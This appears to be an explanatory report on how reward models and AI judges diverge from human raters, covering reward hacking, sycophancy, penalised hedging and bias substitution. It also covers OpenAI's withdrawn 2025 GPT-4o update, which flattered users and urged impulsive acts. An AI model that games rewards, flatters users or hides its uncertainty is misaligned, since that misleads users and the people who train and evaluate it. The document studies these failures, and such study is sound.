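Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 3 and an hour on creative thinking is worth 5. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the best reward for that extra hour is 3 − 2.5, or 0.5. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best reward is −1, so the school should discourage test preparation. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, the school should reward test scores by more than basic skills alone are worth.

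*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this model to AI. A designer who tells a robot to fetch coffee also wants it not to harm people in the break room, but rewarding it only for the coffee may make it less safe. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also builds on the model and argues that it suits AI because the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent.

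The features of a language model's answer can compete with each other, even though the model has no working hours to divide among them. An answer can't both endorse a user's false belief and correct it, so rewarding agreement directly reduces accuracy. In a short answer, caveats leave less room for explanation. Other features support each other, as when clear headings help a reader follow a good argument. So we should expect substance to get worse on some questions and better on others.

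*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it is to guarantee that a substitute reward is "unhackable", meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all possible ways of behaving, including random choices, two genuinely different rewards meet this condition only if one of them is constant, giving all behaviour the same score. This proves that almost any imperfect reward could be exploited, but not that ordinary training will find a way to do it.

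### How reward models differ from people

So far we have assumed that the reward model copies its raters perfectly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this assumption by rewriting AI answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general AI models acting as judges.

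On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models tended to score it higher (0.36). The reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half the pairs on jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% on lists. The reward models favoured agreement about as much as people did, or slightly less, but the AI judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

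The average disagreement between the reward models and the majority of people was 39.4% across all features. This figure can make the models look worse than they are, because if people were evenly split on a pair and each chose at random, even a perfect model of their tastes would disagree with the majority half the time. A more informative measure is how often the exaggerated version was chosen, where the reward models' rate differed from people's by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

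The training data may explain part of the gap. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who supplied the data chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have turned this slight preference into a strong one. To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. The average gap fell to 10.0 points, but disagreement about agreeable answers rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favoured agreement less than people did.

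In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five reward models, including some of the best available, consistently gave answers lower scores for admitting doubt. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. When the correct answer included this phrase, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when those answers expressed no doubt. Training on such scores would teach a model not to express its uncertainty, which would mislead readers trying to decide what to check.

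The same experiments suggest that developers can overcorrect for length. An older reward model overrated long answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that bias, but their models penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer to a maths problem above a long correct one.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, one of which was zero.

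| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, or pieces of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty had changed neither, so the penalty must have caused both shifts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and agreement with users didn't detectably change.

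Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty shifted training pressure from length to confidence. Hedges add words, so the penalty discourages them, and the reward model already favoured confident answers. The loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a shorter answer leaves the model less room to work through a question. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have counted the penalty as a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes for such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

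Correcting several biases together may work better. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited reward models to rely less on features such as length, confidence and agreement, choosing the edits separately for each dataset. Models trained with an edited reward model wrote less padding and agreed less with users, while their answers stayed about as good. But another AI model judged the quality, and AI judges have their own biases. The main comparison also didn't track confidence, where the length penalty had caused problems.

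### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting agreeableness.

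Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

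This is the clearest real case of approval misleading the people who train a model, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The testing had a clearer weakness, because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the training reward and one of the measures in the user trial. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in that trial whether or not its advice had improved.

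OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### Which human findings carry over?

Some findings about human performers depend on things a written AI answer doesn't have, while others depend on how people read and judge. The verdicts in this table are our own.

| Finding in people | Likely mechanism | Does it carry over? | Why |
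|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive lecturers get better ratings | Voice and movement hold attention | Mostly not in text | Lively wording might have some of the same effect, and spoken answers could bring back more of it |
| Markers give neat handwriting higher scores | Poor handwriting makes work look worse | No | All answers appear in the same type, though layout still varies |
| Listeners trust confident advisers | Confidence seems to signal knowledge | Yes | People rely more on confident AI answers, and reward models penalise doubt |
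| Longer essays get higher scores | Length suggests effort and knowledge | Often | People tend to choose longer answers, but some newer reward models penalise them |
| Irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying | Technical detail seems to explain more | Uncertain for people, yes for some reward models | People didn't favour exaggerated jargon in AI answers as the reward models did |
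| Strict grading lowers teaching ratings | Students dislike disappointing results | Partly | An AI can disappoint users by disagreeing, but it doesn't control their grades |
| Repeated statements seem truer | Familiar statements are easier to process | Uncertain | A rater usually sees an answer once, but may have met its claims before |
| Candidates adapt to interviewers | People learn what earns a good score | Yes, probably more strongly | Training directly increases whatever the reward model scores highly |
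| Feedback on accuracy reduces the pull of confidence | Errors become visible | Only where someone checks | Raters seldom learn later whether the answer they chose was right |

The strongest reason to expect worse results from AI training is that ratings shape a model far more often than they shape a person. A lecturer gets ratings once a semester and may not know which habit earned them. During training, a reward model scores a huge number of answers, and every score changes what the model being trained is likely to write next. Lamparth and colleagues needed only 600 training steps to make a model noticeably more confident and less accurate.

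Reputation also restrains a model less than it does a person. A lecturer who bluffs will meet the same students next week, but a rater who compares two anonymous answers can't learn that one of the models is usually overconfident, much like the people who received an adviser's estimates without feedback. Companies have reputations, and OpenAI reversed its update within days, but the training reward was based on individual answers, not on the trust users lose over months.

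Tasks with checkable answers are the best reason for optimism. A developer can run a program a model has written, or compare its answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and ignore how persuasive it sounds. This is like scoring forecasters on outcomes. But under the multitask model, if strong rewards for correct answers compete with qualities that nobody measures, such as admitting doubt or explaining clearly, those qualities may get worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly use strong rewards for checkable questions and weaker ones elsewhere, though what a model learns from one kind of question may affect how it answers the other.

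Researchers can also vary the style of a text far more easily than the style of a person. Ware and Williams had to film an actor giving six lectures. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite 504 research papers in confident and hedged versions with the same scientific content. Six AI reviewers then scored both versions, and each gave the confident one the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one. The reviewer Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version. Rewriting papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers made little difference.

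The reviewers mostly penalised hedging and gave little extra credit for boldness. All six scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Some of the penalty may be a fair response to weaker claims, because the hedged versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and an automated check found that they matched the original content somewhat less closely than the other versions did.

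A developer can run the same kind of test on a reward model before training and on the finished model afterwards. But the test covers only the cues someone thought to vary. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also warn that writers could use such findings to manipulate AI reviewers.
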